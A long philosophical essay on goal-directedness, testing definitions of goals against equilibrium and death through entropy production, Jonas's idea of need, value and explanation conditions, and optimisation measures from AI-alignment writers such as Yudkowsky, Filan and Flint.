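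The hypothesis is not a general law, at least not in this simple form. Suppose 4 amperes flow through two resistors in parallel, one of 1 ohm and the other of 3 ohms. The current divides so that 3 amperes go through the first and 1 through the second, which produces 12 watts of heat. An even split would produce 16. If both resistors are at the same temperature, the actual division therefore produces the *least* entropy. Supporters can answer that the hypothesis applies only under other constraints, but then someone has to specify those constraints in advance.

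Roderick Dewar offered a derivation of the maximum entropy production principle from information theory in 2003. Grinstein and Linsker criticised it in 2007, and in 2009 Dewar presented the principle as a method of inference, in which a failed prediction shows that the modeller has left out a relevant constraint. A rule for making predictions from incomplete information doesn't give the atmosphere a goal, though it may be a good way to build climate models.

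The rate of entropy production is a poor test for goals. A clock does nothing to keep its rate up, although the test does count its stopping as a failure, which seems right, because the clock dissipates energy only while it runs. A hibernating ground squirrel cuts its metabolic rate to a few per cent of normal and may survive the winter because of it. With better insulation, a thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees while the boiler burns less fuel, so it does its job equally well at very different rates.

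### The entropy of possible futures

In *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer used a third quantity, the entropy of the paths that a system could take from now on. They proposed a force that pushes the system towards states with more varied futures:

F = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ).

Here X is the system's present state, τ is how far ahead the calculation extends, and S_c is the entropy of the possible paths over that time. The gradient ∇S_c points in the direction in which S_c rises most steeply, and T_c sets the strength of the force.

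A token on a row of five squares roughly illustrates the calculation. At each step the token moves one square left or right, and it can't leave the row. In two steps, it can take four paths from the middle square, three from the squares on either side of the middle and two from the ends. If the paths available from each square are equally likely, their entropy is 2 bits in the middle, about 1.6 on either side and 1 at the ends. The force would push the token toward the middle.

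Wissner-Gross and Freer found the same result for a simulated particle in a box. In another simulation, a pole hung from a cart that could slide from side to side. The force moved the cart to swing the pole up and keep it upright, although nobody had set this as a target. An upright pole can easily fall either way and reach many other positions, whereas a hanging one takes time and effort to raise.

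The pole would count as goal-directed by many of the earlier tests, since it recovers from small pushes and the cart uses a separate supply of energy. But the programmers added the force. Ordinary physics does not supply such a force, since a real gas molecule in a sealed box spends as much time near the walls as in an equal volume at the centre. In the simulation, a computer had to explore possible futures before moving the cart. This is a way to build a machine that behaves as if it had a goal, but it doesn't explain why a cart in a physics laboratory would have one.

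Hilbert Kappen raised a technical objection in a comment the same year. If random disturbances have the same strength in every state, and time passes in discrete steps, each step adds the same amount to the entropy of the system's possible futures, wherever the system starts. S_c is then the same everywhere, and the force is zero. The token experiences a force only because the ends of the row block some of its moves.

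Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis objected in the *New Yorker* that intelligent behaviour often closes off options. An ape that likes grapes eats them instead of keeping its choices open, and people give up options when they marry. Wissner-Gross and Freer could reply that eating keeps the ape alive, which gives it more possible futures later, but this depends on the time span used in the calculation. It is also hard to see how this reply could explain an octopus that starves beside her eggs.

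Whether this measure reverses Jonas's conclusion depends on what an observer counts. If the observer counts the mouse's movements, death seems to be the state that such a force would be least likely to produce, because a dead mouse can't run left or right. But bacteria and crows can scatter the molecules of a carcass over a whole field, so an observer who counts molecular paths might find more variety there than in the living mouse. A thermostat poses the opposite difficulty, because it narrows the range of future room temperatures. Organisms, as the free energy principle describes them, similarly keep to a limited set of expected states.

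### Jonas on need

None of these quantities measures what Jonas thought the torpedo lacked. At the end of his 1953 critique, he argued that living things act because they have needs. An animal must continually renew itself through metabolism, the chemical activity by which it takes in material, uses it and gets rid of waste. Hunger and fear, rather than the signals that reach its sense organs, make some things worth pursuing and others worth avoiding.

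A machine with feedback exists whether it is running or at rest, but an organism exists only as long as it keeps going. Jonas concluded that "There is no analogue in the machine to the instinct of self-preservation" (quoted in Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015, *The meaning of life*). Both machines and organisms can run down, but death is the opposite of an organism's goal because it is the failure of the activity that kept the organism in existence.

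Jonas developed the idea in later work. An organism keeps its form by exchanging its matter, whereas a stone stays the same stone because its matter stays in place. The organism is therefore partly independent of any particular matter, but it always needs more. Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux (2020), in *The Dialectical Dynamic of Life's Self-Preservation in Hans Jonas' Philosophical Biology*, stress that self-maintenance doesn't mean staying unchanged. A tadpole, for example, has to lose its gills and tail to become a frog. Self-maintenance is therefore unlike holding a room at 20 degrees, because the organism grows and changes while maintaining itself.

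It is less clear how an observer can tell that an organism is *concerned* for its existence. Jonas held that there is no teleology without inwardness, and that only a living being can recognise life from its own experience. According to *Naturalized Teleology*, he grounded the reality of purpose in phenomenology, the study of lived experience, rather than in scientific explanation. This approach may work for a dog that whines at an empty bowl, but it is much harder to apply to a bacterium.

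Later accounts kept the idea of self-maintenance but did not base it on inner experience. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set three conditions for being an agent. The system must distinguish itself from its surroundings by its own activity. It must itself adjust how it interacts with those surroundings. It must also make these adjustments according to a norm set by its own continued existence, so that some count as successes and others as failures. A soaring buzzard can meet the second condition even though the air provides the energy, so this account avoids one of the odd results of the 1943 division between active and passive behaviour.

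Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich give a more detailed account in *What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?* They call a part a "constraint" if it directs a process without being used up by it. The heart directs the flow of blood, for example, and the lungs direct the exchange of gases. The heart needs the oxygen that the lungs take in, and the lungs need the blood that the heart pumps. Mossio and Bich call this mutual dependence among constraints "closure". Through it, an organism's activity helps to produce the conditions for that same activity, and this loop gives the organism an end, which is to go on existing.

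A cycle of events is not enough for closure. Seawater evaporates, forms clouds, falls as rain and runs back to the sea, but each stage turns into the next. The cloud doesn't stay in place and direct the rain the way a heart stays in place and pumps blood.

### The candle flame

A candle flame meets a simple definition of self-maintenance. Its heat melts the wax, which climbs the wick and turns to vapour that fuels the flame. The hot gases rise, carrying away waste and drawing in fresh air from below. The flame stays far from equilibrium through its own activity and ceases to exist when that activity stops, whereas a stopped clock is still a clock. If needing something only means depending on a continual supply of it, the flame needs wax and oxygen.

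Perry had a reason to exclude the flame, because it does nothing to counter a disturbance. A candle flame shrinks when the wax runs out, while an animal short of food, in Perry's description of hunger, searches more actively. Perry also described what he called preparatory adjustment, in which an animal responds before harm arrives, as a flame never does. A migrating bird, for example, leaves for the south in autumn, before the cold can weaken it.

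Although a wildfire travels to new fuel, it spreads fastest where dry fuel is plentiful and close by, and it does nothing extra to reach fuel when there is a shortage. The philosopher Mark Bickhard makes a similar distinction. A flame has only one way of maintaining itself, while some bacteria have more than one and switch between them according to their circumstances. They keep swimming when the sugar around them gets richer and tumble to change direction when it gets poorer.

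Mossio and Bich can also exclude the flame because it does not make its own wick and has no set of parts that build and repair one another. Requiring a system to rebuild its parts doesn't always exclude the same things as requiring it to adjust. A simple chemical system might rebuild all its parts without adjusting to anything, and a robot that adjusts to everything might rebuild none of its parts.

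### Machines that maintain themselves

A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its battery is low. It responds to a shortage as a hungry animal does, and like Perry's imaginary self-winding clock, it restores what its own activity has used up. But if the owner unplugs the dock and goes away for a year, the robot will probably still be intact and need only a charge. Jonas would say that the robot has nothing at stake, because it continues to exist when its activity stops.

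By contrast, an organisational account should count a machine as having an end if it had to replace its own parts continually and would fall apart if it stopped doing so, because closure doesn't require carbon or cells. Jonas could still deny that the machine had any inner concern for itself, but he would need evidence other than its activity.

Some organisms cause the opposite difficulty. A tardigrade, an animal usually less than a millimetre long, can dry out until its metabolism is almost undetectable, then revive years later in a drop of water. Clinics store human embryos in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C. If an organism exists only while its activity continues, an embryo stops existing when frozen and a different one appears when it thaws, which is hard to believe. A defender of this view can reply that the embryo's organisation survives and only its activity pauses. But a stopped clock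 also keeps its organisation, and winding can restart it. The two still differ in that the embryo goes on to build its own body, whereas a clockmaker has to make the clock's wheels.

Requiring self-maintenance therefore excludes the clock's stopping and the organism's death as goals, but it also excludes the goals of the thermostat and the torpedo. A thermostat doesn't keep itself in existence by holding the room at 20 degrees, and a torpedo with a warhead destroys itself when it succeeds. Jonas would have welcomed this result. But if the torpedo has a goal in even a thin sense, self-maintenance can't define goal-directed behaviour in general, though it can still explain what makes a goal a thing's *own*.

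### Animals that die in reproducing

Pacific salmon stop feeding as they return to their rivers, spend their reserves on the journey upstream and die soon after spawning. Biologists do not describe swimming upriver as a mistake because, as *Goal attributions in biology* notes, they commonly treat evolved traits as means to survival *and* reproduction. In salmon, reproduction comes at the expense of survival. If the norm for everything a salmon does were its own continued existence, swimming upriver would be a mistake, and the fish would do better to stay at sea.

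Cristian Saborido, Mossio and Alvaro Moreno answered in 2011 by extending the self-maintaining system over more than one generation. Parents and offspring form an organisation that outlasts any of its members, and spawning helps to maintain it. This makes sense of the journey upstream. But the parent's death then no longer counts as a failure of the activity, just as the death of one skin cell doesn't count as a failure of the mouse. A worker honeybee that dies after stinging a badger usually has no offspring, so the system has to be extended again to include the colony. Unless there are grounds for where the system ends other than saving the account, an observer can describe almost any death as helping to maintain something.

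Nahas argues that the autonomy theory, his name for accounts like Mossio and Bich's, explains how an organism's purposiveness is physically possible, but only by taking a narrow view of what its goals can be. In his view, an agent pursues a way of life, which consists of many goal-directed activities that fit together over its whole life cycle. Going to sea, returning and spawning all belong to a salmon's way of life, so they can be its goals without prolonging its life.

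Dying after spawning is also a regular part of a salmon's life cycle, so regularity can't make something part of its way of life in the relevant sense. That must depend on how its activities fit together. A female salmon chooses gravel with water running through it, digs a hollow with her tail and covers the eggs once a male has fertilised them. She looks for another way to the gravel if a fallen tree blocks her path, but she doesn't look for another way to die if she escapes from a bear.

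## Must a goal be good, or explain the behaviour?

A Pacific salmon's journey upriver ends in its death, but biologists say the fish makes the journey to spawn. Two conditions might explain why spawning is the goal and death isn't. One is that a goal must be good for someone or something. The other is that a goal must help explain why the behaviour happened.

### The last stage and the best stage

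In *Physics*, Aristotle started from something close to the definition that Jonas attacked. He wrote that if a thing changes continuously and the change has a last stage, that stage is the end, or "that for the sake of which". But he immediately added that a last stage is an end only if it is also the best. He therefore called it absurd for a poet to say of death, "he has the end for the sake of which he was born". The poet's Greek word was *teleutē*, which can mean either a finish or a death and is related to *telos*, a goal. The English word "end" is similarly ambiguous.

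This restriction rules out most deaths as goals, but an observer still has to decide what "best" means. Suppose a mug of tea cools from 80 degrees to 20. For someone who likes tea at 60 degrees, the best stage comes early, so the last stage is not a goal. For someone who likes it at room temperature, the last stage is the best, so it is a goal. The tea cools in the same way in both cases, and it would be odd for the drinker's taste to decide whether it has a goal.

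Aristotle meant the good of the thing that changes. Hippler (1995), in *Modern Confusions about the Final Cause*, thinks health is Aristotle's clearest example, because a body tends towards health whatever the person intends. Aristotle recommended a law ordering pregnant women to walk every day to worship the gods of childbirth. A woman might go out of piety or to obey the law, but either way the walk would be good for her body. By the same reasoning, a diet of doughnuts frustrates the end of eating even if someone chooses it freely.

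But Aristotle also thought that earth and fire have natural places, and Hippler defends the idea that moving there is good for them because it helps to preserve them. On this view, a stone ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl is moving towards its good. So the value condition excludes the ball only if we already believe that balls have no good of their own.

### Whose good?

Andrew Woodfield revived the value condition in *Teleology* (1976). He argued that all statements about goals and functions share the core claim that a thing does something because this contributes to an end, and that the end is good. Koons (1998) calls this the normative account and contrasts it with causal accounts and with Darwinian ones, which rely on natural selection.

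The shared core is less unified than it looks, because it uses "good" in two senses. When a man buys a ladder to reach his roof, the end is good in that he wants it, but when a plant turns its leaves to the light, the end is good in that it benefits the plant. The two senses can conflict, as when a smoker wants a cigarette that will harm him.

Bedau used value to explain why a marble in a bowl has no goal. Each of the stricter conditions he had tried either let in some systems without goals or excluded some that have them. He imagined an animal that keeps its balance as long as a marble-like object stays at the bottom of a bowl-like organ. He also imagined people who put a marble and bowl on a surface to test how stable the surface is. In both cases the marble rolls exactly as before, but it contributes to a goal because something now benefits from the rolling. Being part of a larger system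 isn't enough to explain the difference, since a solar system could contain a marble in a bowl without anything in it having a goal.

He also said that one thing is good for another when it promotes or is part of the other's interests, and those interests don't depend on what anyone else values. Water is good for a plant in this sense, even though the plant has no attitude towards it. A steady flow of water also sustains the vortex in a draining bath, but it isn't good for the vortex, which has no interests. This answers Hippler's point about the elements if we accept that stones, like the vortex, have no interests. Bedau admitted that explaining why some things have interests would take a theory of value, which he didn't offer.

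A thermostat has no interests in this sense, because it is no better off at 20 degrees than at 15. But Bedau required only that the behaviour be good for something, and he counted the governor of a steam engine as goal-directed because it benefits the people who use the engine. A thermostat meets this requirement because it benefits the people in the house, though a requirement of self-maintenance would exclude it. Tugby also considers thermostats arguably goal-directed, but he leaves the question of value aside because it depends on difficult issues in ethics.

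If the family goes away for a fortnight and leaves the heating on by mistake, the thermostat may benefit nobody, but it would be strange if it lost its goal when they left. Bedau allows for such cases in a note, accepting that someone may only have believed or intended the behaviour to be valuable.

The same allowance helps with harmful goals. A burglar's goal is bad for the householder, but the burglar thinks it is good for him. A smoker may know that a cigarette is bad for her overall and still expect some relief from it. Hippler follows a long tradition in saying that a desired thing must seem good in some way, even if it isn't.

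A moth has no beliefs about what is good, and it gains nothing from circling a lamp. Many insects stay level in flight by turning their backs to the brightest part of their surroundings. At night this is normally the sky, but a lamp can trap them in the manoeuvre. A defender of the value condition can therefore say that the moth's goal is to fly level and that circling the lamp is an accident. In other cases, the behaviour benefits a different organism. A mouse infected with the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* loses some of its fear of cats, which is bad for the mouse but good for the parasite, because it reproduces sexually only in cats.

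An outcome can be good without being a goal, even if every goal is good. A person asleep in a closed bedroom benefits when gases spread, since otherwise the air she breathes out would collect around her face, but nobody concludes that the gases spread for her sake. Bedau therefore called value a necessary but not sufficient condition.

Godfrey-Smith (1993), *Functions*, gives a more realistic example from the work of the biologist Richard Levins. Fruit flies develop faster in the heat and end up smaller. Small flies dry out more easily, so large flies do better in dry places. For one Middle Eastern population, the hot areas are humid, so the flies grow large where the air is dry. Around Puerto Rico, the hot areas are dry, so the flies are small where they need to be large. The Middle Eastern flies benefit from an effect of temperature on their chemistry that would occur whether or not it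 helped them. Godfrey-Smith concludes that adjusting the flies' size to the humidity is not the function of this chemistry.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher would probably disagree. He held that if a screw falls into a machine and happens to make a connection the designer overlooked, making that connection is the screw's function. If he is right, a lucky benefit can be a function when it meets a need of a designed system. But the question was why the flies grow to different sizes, and the benefit doesn't help to answer it.

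### Does the behaviour occur because of the end?

The philosopher Charles Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who debated with Rosenblueth and Wiener) made explanation central in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964). In his account, behaviour is directed to a goal if it occurs because the goal requires it. Suppose a box stands between a cat and a mouse. The cat must go round the box to reach the mouse, and it does. An observer can work out what the situation requires before the cat moves, so the explanation refers to a present fact and not to a future cause.

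"Required" is too strong a word for many cases. The cat can go round the box to the left or to the right, and neither route is required. Larry Wright's version, in *Teleological Explanations* (1976), avoids this problem. A thing S does B for the sake of G if and only if

1. B tends to bring about G, and
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

Koons attributes these two clauses to Charles Taylor as well as to Wright. Perry set nearly the same requirement in 1917, when he said that an event happens for the sake of its sequel only if it happens because it has that sequel.

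Most of Jonas's examples satisfy Wright's first clause, so the second has to exclude them. A rough test of the second clause is to find a situation where the behaviour would not lead to the outcome, and see whether the behaviour still happens. If it does, its tendency to produce the outcome was probably not the reason for it.

| Behaviour | Outcome | Situation in which it would not lead there | Does it still happen? |
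|---|---|---|---|
| A ball rolls down the side of a bowl | Rest at the bottom | There is no friction | Yes |
| A spring drives a clock's hands | The clock stops | Someone winds it every night | Yes |
| Gas molecules move about | Even density | A pump keeps returning them to one corner | Yes |
| A hedgehog's organs wear out | Death | A vet replaces each organ in time | Yes |
| A boiler fires in a cold room | The room reaches 20 degrees | The radiators have no water in them | Yes, that evening |
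| A torpedo's rudder turns it towards a sound | Contact with the ship | The sound comes from a decoy | Yes, on that run |

The ball, the clock, the gas and the hedgehog all fail the second clause. Most of what a hedgehog does fails the first clause too, because eating slugs and curling up postpone its death. Ageing tends to bring death about, but this tendency probably doesn't explain why animals age. In 1957 the biologist George Williams proposed that some genes spread because they help young animals, although they harm old ones. Such a gene would have spread at least as well without the harm.

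The clock passes the test for a different outcome, showing the time. Its hands turn as they do because their turning shows the time, which is why a clockmaker connected them to the spring. By Wright's clauses, the clock therefore has a goal that Rosenblueth and colleagues said it didn't have, but this isn't the goal that Jonas derived from their definition.

The thermostat is harder because the boiler fires when a metal strip in the thermostat bends, whether or not firing will warm the room. If the radiators are empty, it may fire all evening. But the manufacturer connected the strip to the switch this way because the arrangement warms cold rooms. If it had cooled them, customers would have returned the thermostats. So the second clause holds for the arrangement, though not for an individual firing.

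The same applies to animals. A snake may strike at a rubber frog, though that strike does not tend to provide food. Snakes have the habit of striking because earlier strikes caught real frogs. In such cases, "because" refers to a kind of behaviour and its history, not to a single movement.

### Can the same behaviour have a mechanism and a goal?

If the bending of a metal strip fully explains why the boiler fires, mentioning the goal may seem unnecessary. Charles Taylor thought that explanations by goals compete with mechanistic ones, so a complete mechanism would show that the behaviour wasn't directed to a goal. Jonathan Bennett gave a more limited version of this argument in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*. When a chameleon flicks out its tongue and catches a fly, we may suppose that it wants the fly and thinks this is how to get it. Bennett expected thoughtful people to give up that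 explanation if one simple mechanism turned out to connect the fly's position with the tongue's movement.

The chameleon example concerns wants and beliefs, so it doesn't rule out a goal in Wright's sense. The mechanism explains how the tongue reaches the fly, but chameleons have the mechanism because it helped earlier chameleons catch food.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a goal must be good or explain the behaviour. According to Hippler, the medieval philosopher William of Ockham thought that it makes sense to ask what men are fighting for, but not what a fire is burning for, because fire acts by natural necessity. According to Meyer (1992), Aristotle held that front teeth grow sharp because sharp teeth are good for biting, and that roots grow downwards because nourishment lies below. Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle thought the materials could also make such results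 necessary. Hippler thinks he did, and cites Aristotle's remark that breathing serves an end and also follows necessarily from the heating and cooling of the body.

Hippler's reading seems more promising for a thermostat. An engineer can explain every movement of its bimetallic strip by the expansion of the two metals, but that doesn't explain why someone attached the strip to a boiler.

### Effects that keep their causes in place

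In 1976 the philosopher Christopher Boorse described a leak that seems to satisfy Wright's clauses. Gas escapes from a faulty hose in a laboratory. A scientist comes to seal the hose, breathes in the gas and loses consciousness. The leak tends to keep him unconscious, and it continues because it has this effect, since he would have sealed the hose if the gas had been harmless. But nobody would say that the hose is leaking in order to knock him out.

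Godfrey-Smith adapts another of Boorse's examples, in which a small rock holds up a larger one in a fast stream. Without the weight of the larger rock, the current would carry the small rock away, so the small rock is there because it holds the larger one up. Similarly, a floating stick may drift against a rock, where its shape makes an eddy that presses it against the rock. The stick goes on making the eddy because the eddy holds it in position.

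The philosopher Ruth Millikan's account of functions excludes these examples because it requires reproduction and selection. Roughly, the function of a heart is whatever earlier hearts did that explains why hearts exist today. The leak, the small rock and the stick are not copies of earlier ones, and no selection process produced them.

Millikan's requirement makes the account less general. Suppose a dog discovers by accident that it can open a gate by pushing the latch with its nose, and then does so every morning. It pushes the latch because pushing has let it out before, so Wright's clauses fit well, but no earlier dog in its family opened gates. Godfrey-Smith raises the same difficulty about the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of meaning, in which learning gives a brain state a function because of what that state indicates. A defender of Millikan might treat each push as a copy of the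 last, but this stretches the idea of reproduction.

Selection may not be enough to give something a purpose either. In *Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?* (1991), Bedau imagined a lifeless world where crystals undergo natural selection, because some have flaws that help them spread and they pass these flaws on to new crystals. Bedau thought that the flaws would have no purpose, because nothing there benefits from anything. Someone could reply that the flaws do have functions, and it is hard to see what would settle the matter.

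Adding the value condition to Wright's clauses excludes the crystals, the rocks and the stick, if we agree that none of them has interests. It also excludes the leak, which benefits nobody. But if the scientist had been about to start a dangerous experiment, the leak might have saved his life. To exclude the leak in that case, we must require that the behaviour occur *because* it does some good. The leak would have continued whether or not the experiment was dangerous, so it fails this stronger requirement.

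The leak also doesn't compensate for disturbances. If another scientist arrives in a gas mask, the gas flows out as before and she seals the hose, whereas a dog that finds the latch tied down may try another gate. Requiring compensation as well as Wright's clauses would therefore exclude Boorse's example without mentioning value or reproduction.

Wright's clauses can also exclude too much. For centuries people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a compass and straightedge. Ferdinand von Lindemann's work of 1882 showed that this was impossible. None of their drawings tended to produce such a square, but squaring the circle was clearly their goal. An account based on belief and desire, like Richard Taylor's, handles this case easily, because these people believed their methods might work. For people, then, the second clause probably needs to be that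 someone acts because they *expect* the action to bring about the goal.

### Deaths that are goals

A person can have death as a goal. Someone who intends to die by suicide acts because they expect the act to be fatal, and would not do it if they learned it would be harmless. A person who smokes for forty years and dies of lung cancer also does something that tends to cause death, but smokes in spite of this. A person can also expect to die without having death as a goal. A woman who runs into a burning house to fetch her child may think she will probably die, but if they both get out alive, she has achieved everything she set out to do.

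Suicide meets the value condition only in Bedau's weaker form, in which someone believes the outcome is good. That belief may not last, since most people who survive an attempt do not go on to die by suicide.

Death can also have a function in organisms without beliefs. Biologists have traced the descent of every cell in *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. A developing hermaphrodite forms 1,090 cells, not counting the germ line that produces eggs and sperm. The same 131 cells die in each normal hermaphrodite, usually soon after they form, leaving 959. An enzyme called CED-3 cuts up proteins inside the dying cell, and neighbouring cells swallow the remains. In mutants without working CED-3, nearly all of the 131 cells survive.

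CED-3 tends to kill the cell it acts in, and worms probably have this machinery because killing certain cells helped their ancestors. The benefit is to the worm rather than the cell that dies. It is hard to measure, since mutants that keep the extra cells look and behave much like other worms in the laboratory. The benefit is clearer in some other animals. In a human embryo, for example, cell death helps separate the fingers.

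Biologists also kill particular cells in these worms with a laser to find out what the cells do. A cell killed this way and a cell that dies through CED-3 both end up dead, but only the second death is a goal, because the worm's own machinery exists to bring it about. The worm itself dies after two or three weeks, and this death is probably only an outcome, not a goal.

A definition that prohibited death as a goal would be wrong about the 131 cells and about suicide. Jonas's reductio works without this prohibition, because the unacceptable consequence is that everything alive has death as its goal merely because it dies.

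### What the conditions cost

An observer who sees only a dead cell can't tell whether CED-3 or a laser killed it. Watching the whole process would help in this case, but it wouldn't in every case. Suppose a steam pipe in an abandoned factory has warped so that it lets more steam through when the room gets colder, and by luck this keeps the room at 20 degrees. The pipe behaves like a thermostat, but not because doing so warms the room. A painter then rents the room, notices how comfortable it is and tells the landlord not to replace the pipe. From then on the pipe is there partly because it keeps the room warm, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

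Observers can sometimes establish why a behaviour occurs without examining the mechanism inside. In 1980 the psychologist L. J. Hammond trained thirsty rats to press a lever for water, then arranged for water to arrive just as often when they hadn't pressed. The rats pressed much less. This is good evidence that they had been pressing because pressing brought water. But Hammond needed many presses and a change in the conditions to show this, because a single press followed by a drink would have looked the same whatever the reason for the press.

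For inherited behaviour, the observer may need to know about the animal's ancestors. Godfrey-Smith thinks the relevant history is fairly recent, and that a trait's function is whatever has led selection to maintain it, even if it first spread for another reason. John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed in 1987 that a trait's function depends on its present propensity to succeed under selection, not on its past. Their version would let a biologist ignore ancestors, but the biologist would still need to know how well animals with the trait would survive and reproduce, and the final condition of one animal doesn't show this.

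The value condition requires another kind of knowledge. Bedau points out that it concerns interests, not morality, and that a botanist can find out by ordinary investigation whether a plant is healthy. A behavioural observer could therefore measure the plant's growth or count its seeds, but would first have to choose which to measure. If the observer counts seeds because producing seeds is one of the plant's goals, they are already using the goal to decide what is good for the plant, so value can't be what identifies the goal.

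Bedau replies to such worries that concepts which explain one another can still be informative. That may be enough for a philosophical theory of goals and goods, but it is less useful to someone following the 1943 method, who wants to identify a plant's goals from its behaviour. Bedau also says that his condition is compatible with the view that observers project value onto nature. But if they do, they may project goals too, and an observer who calls death the best stage of life will need some other reason not to call it the goal.

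## Do definitions of an optimiser by its target states count equilibrium as a goal?

Mathematicians use "optimisation" for finding the value that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. Since 2008, several AI researchers have extended the word to physical processes, such as people building a house. They define it by which states a process reaches, out of all those it might have reached. Their definitions don't mention needs, desires or what is good for anyone, and an observer can calculate a score for a spreading gas or a dying mouse.

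### Counting the bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring how small a target a process hits. The calculation needs an ordering of the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a way of measuring how large any group of outcomes is, which can be a simple count. If p is the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the actual one, then

optimisation power = log₂(1/p) bits.

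Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good, so the best of eight outcomes scores 3 bits, and an outcome that only one in a million matches scores about 20.

The box of 100 numbered molecules has 2^100 microstates, because each molecule can be on the left or the right. If a more even split counts as better, a gas with 45 or 55 molecules on the left scores only 0.46 bits, because about 73 per cent of the microstates are at least that even. If having more molecules on the left counts as better instead, a gas with all 100 there scores 100 bits.

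An observer could instead treat the 101 possible left-hand counts, from 0 to 100, as the outcomes. The band from 45 to 55 contains 11 of them, so it scores 3.2 bits.

| Molecules on the left | Share of microstates | Bits | Share of the 101 counts | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60 | 96% | 0.05 | 21 in 101 | 2.3 |
| 45 to 55 | 73% | 0.46 | 11 in 101 | 3.2 |
| Exactly 50 | 8% | 3.7 | 1 in 101 | 6.7 |
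| All 100 | 1 in 2^100 | 100 | 1 in 101 | 6.7 |

The second method gives an exactly even split the same score as a completely crowded one, although far more arrangements fit the even split. The two methods disagree more as the number of molecules increases. With 10,000 molecules, the band from 45 to 55 per cent scores less than a billionth of a billionth of a bit by microstates, but still 3.3 bits by counts.

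Microstates are preferable to counts here because Yudkowsky meant the score to reflect how improbable an outcome would be without optimisation, and the molecules' random jumps make every microstate, but not every count, equally likely in the long run. He also wrote that "optimization will prove futile if you have maxentropy preferences". Someone who wants only disorder has hardly anything left to achieve, because nearly every state is already about as disordered as it can be.

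Other cases have no such obvious baseline. Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) gives the example of space probes that land on a planet hidden by cloud. The probes roll long distances and end up in clusters, which is very surprising until one learns that the planet is covered in craters. Or suppose a marble comes to rest within a millimetre of the centre of a bowl 10 centimetres in radius. Seen from above, that spot is one ten-thousandth of the bowl's area, so the marble scores about 13 bits if every part of that area is treated as equally likely, but almost none if the observer expects marbles to roll downhill.

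This doesn't distinguish the marble from a thermostat, because an engineer who knows that the thermostat works also expects the room to be at 20 degrees. To credit the thermostat, the observer has to ask what the temperature would have been without it. But without the bowl, the marble would have rolled across the table, so by the same test the observer has to credit the bowl too.

A more basic problem, which Altair pointed out in the discussion of his draft, is that someone can declare whatever path a system followed to be the ordering. A clock then scores well for stopping and a hedgehog for dying. Yudkowsky's own safeguard was that describing a system as an optimiser must make its future easier to predict than a simpler description would. If a coin always lands heads, nobody needs to say that it *wants* to. This safeguard may well exclude the clock, but it tests predictions rather than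 the size of the target. The number of bits measures how well a process did by a given ordering, so an observer must already have the goal before using it.

### Bottle caps and livers

Daniel Filan (2018), in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, objected to a family of definitions in which he included Yudkowsky's. Under these definitions, a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. He wanted a definition that would let a programmer examine code and tell whether it contained an optimiser before running it.

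His first counterexample, which Abram Demski suggested, is the cap on a water bottle. Without the cap, the water would probably evaporate or spill, but the cap is only a rigid object that someone else designed to keep the water in. Filan admitted that this wasn't entirely compelling, because Yudkowsky could reply that "rigid object" is the simpler description. That reply made Filan uneasy, since he thought a clumsy optimiser should still count as one even if its mistakes are easy to predict from its code.

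His second counterexample is his liver. A liver is hard to describe simply, and without one he would die and earn nothing. It is also hard to think of anything else his liver could do that would make him much richer. The definition therefore implies that his liver optimises his bank balance, though it actually removes toxins, makes proteins and helps with digestion.

The definition's two comparisons can also lead to opposite conclusions about death, and only the second conclusion is sensible. If a hedgehog had never existed, it could not have died, so by the first comparison it is extremely effective at bringing about its own death. But if its heart and lungs behaved at random, it would die within minutes, so by the second comparison it is good at staying alive.

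Filan later described cases of the opposite kind in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt had imagined people who act freely even though something would have made them do the same thing anyway. Suppose a house has a spare thermostat that takes over if the first one fails. The first thermostat controls the heat, but it makes no difference to the temperature, because the room would be at 20 degrees without it.

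Filan concluded that a better definition should refer to what happens inside the system. He counts gradient ascent, which climbs towards a function's highest value, as optimisation because he can see that each step improves the result a little. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper that used his bottle cap example, defined an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. This excludes the marble, the gas and the clock. It also excludes almost every death, since a dying animal rarely contains anything searching for ways to die. But *Selection vs Control* (2019) points out that the definition leaves out control processes, such as thermostats. In a later review of his own post, Filan wrote that he knew of no definition based on mechanism that avoided his counterexamples.

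### Flint's optimising systems

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defined an *optimising system* as a whole physical system that tends to evolve from anywhere in a broad basin of attraction towards a smaller target set, and continues to do so despite disturbances. He ignored the question of which part of the system does the optimising.

One of his examples is a computer program that finds the square root of two. It starts with an estimate of 1.0 and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error. If someone overwrites the estimate halfway through, the later steps correct the change and the program still reaches the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after such a change. Another example is a team of builders shut in a chamber with their food, materials and plans. If a visitor knocks down a wall, the builders rebuild it.

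| System | Is it an optimising system? | Flint's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Yes, weakly | It reaches the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even after a push |
| The same ball with a robot that has the goal of getting it to the bottom | Yes, more strongly | The robot can also lift it over a barrier |
| Growing tree | Yes | It grows to full size even if someone cuts it at the base |
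| Moving billiard balls | No | Moving one ball changes where they all stop |
| Satellite in orbit | No | After a push, it stays in its new orbit |
| Water in a capped bottle | No | The water starts in the target set, and a molecule that gets out doesn't return |
| Universe approaching maximum entropy | No, or extremely weakly | Almost all of its possible configurations are already close to maximum entropy |

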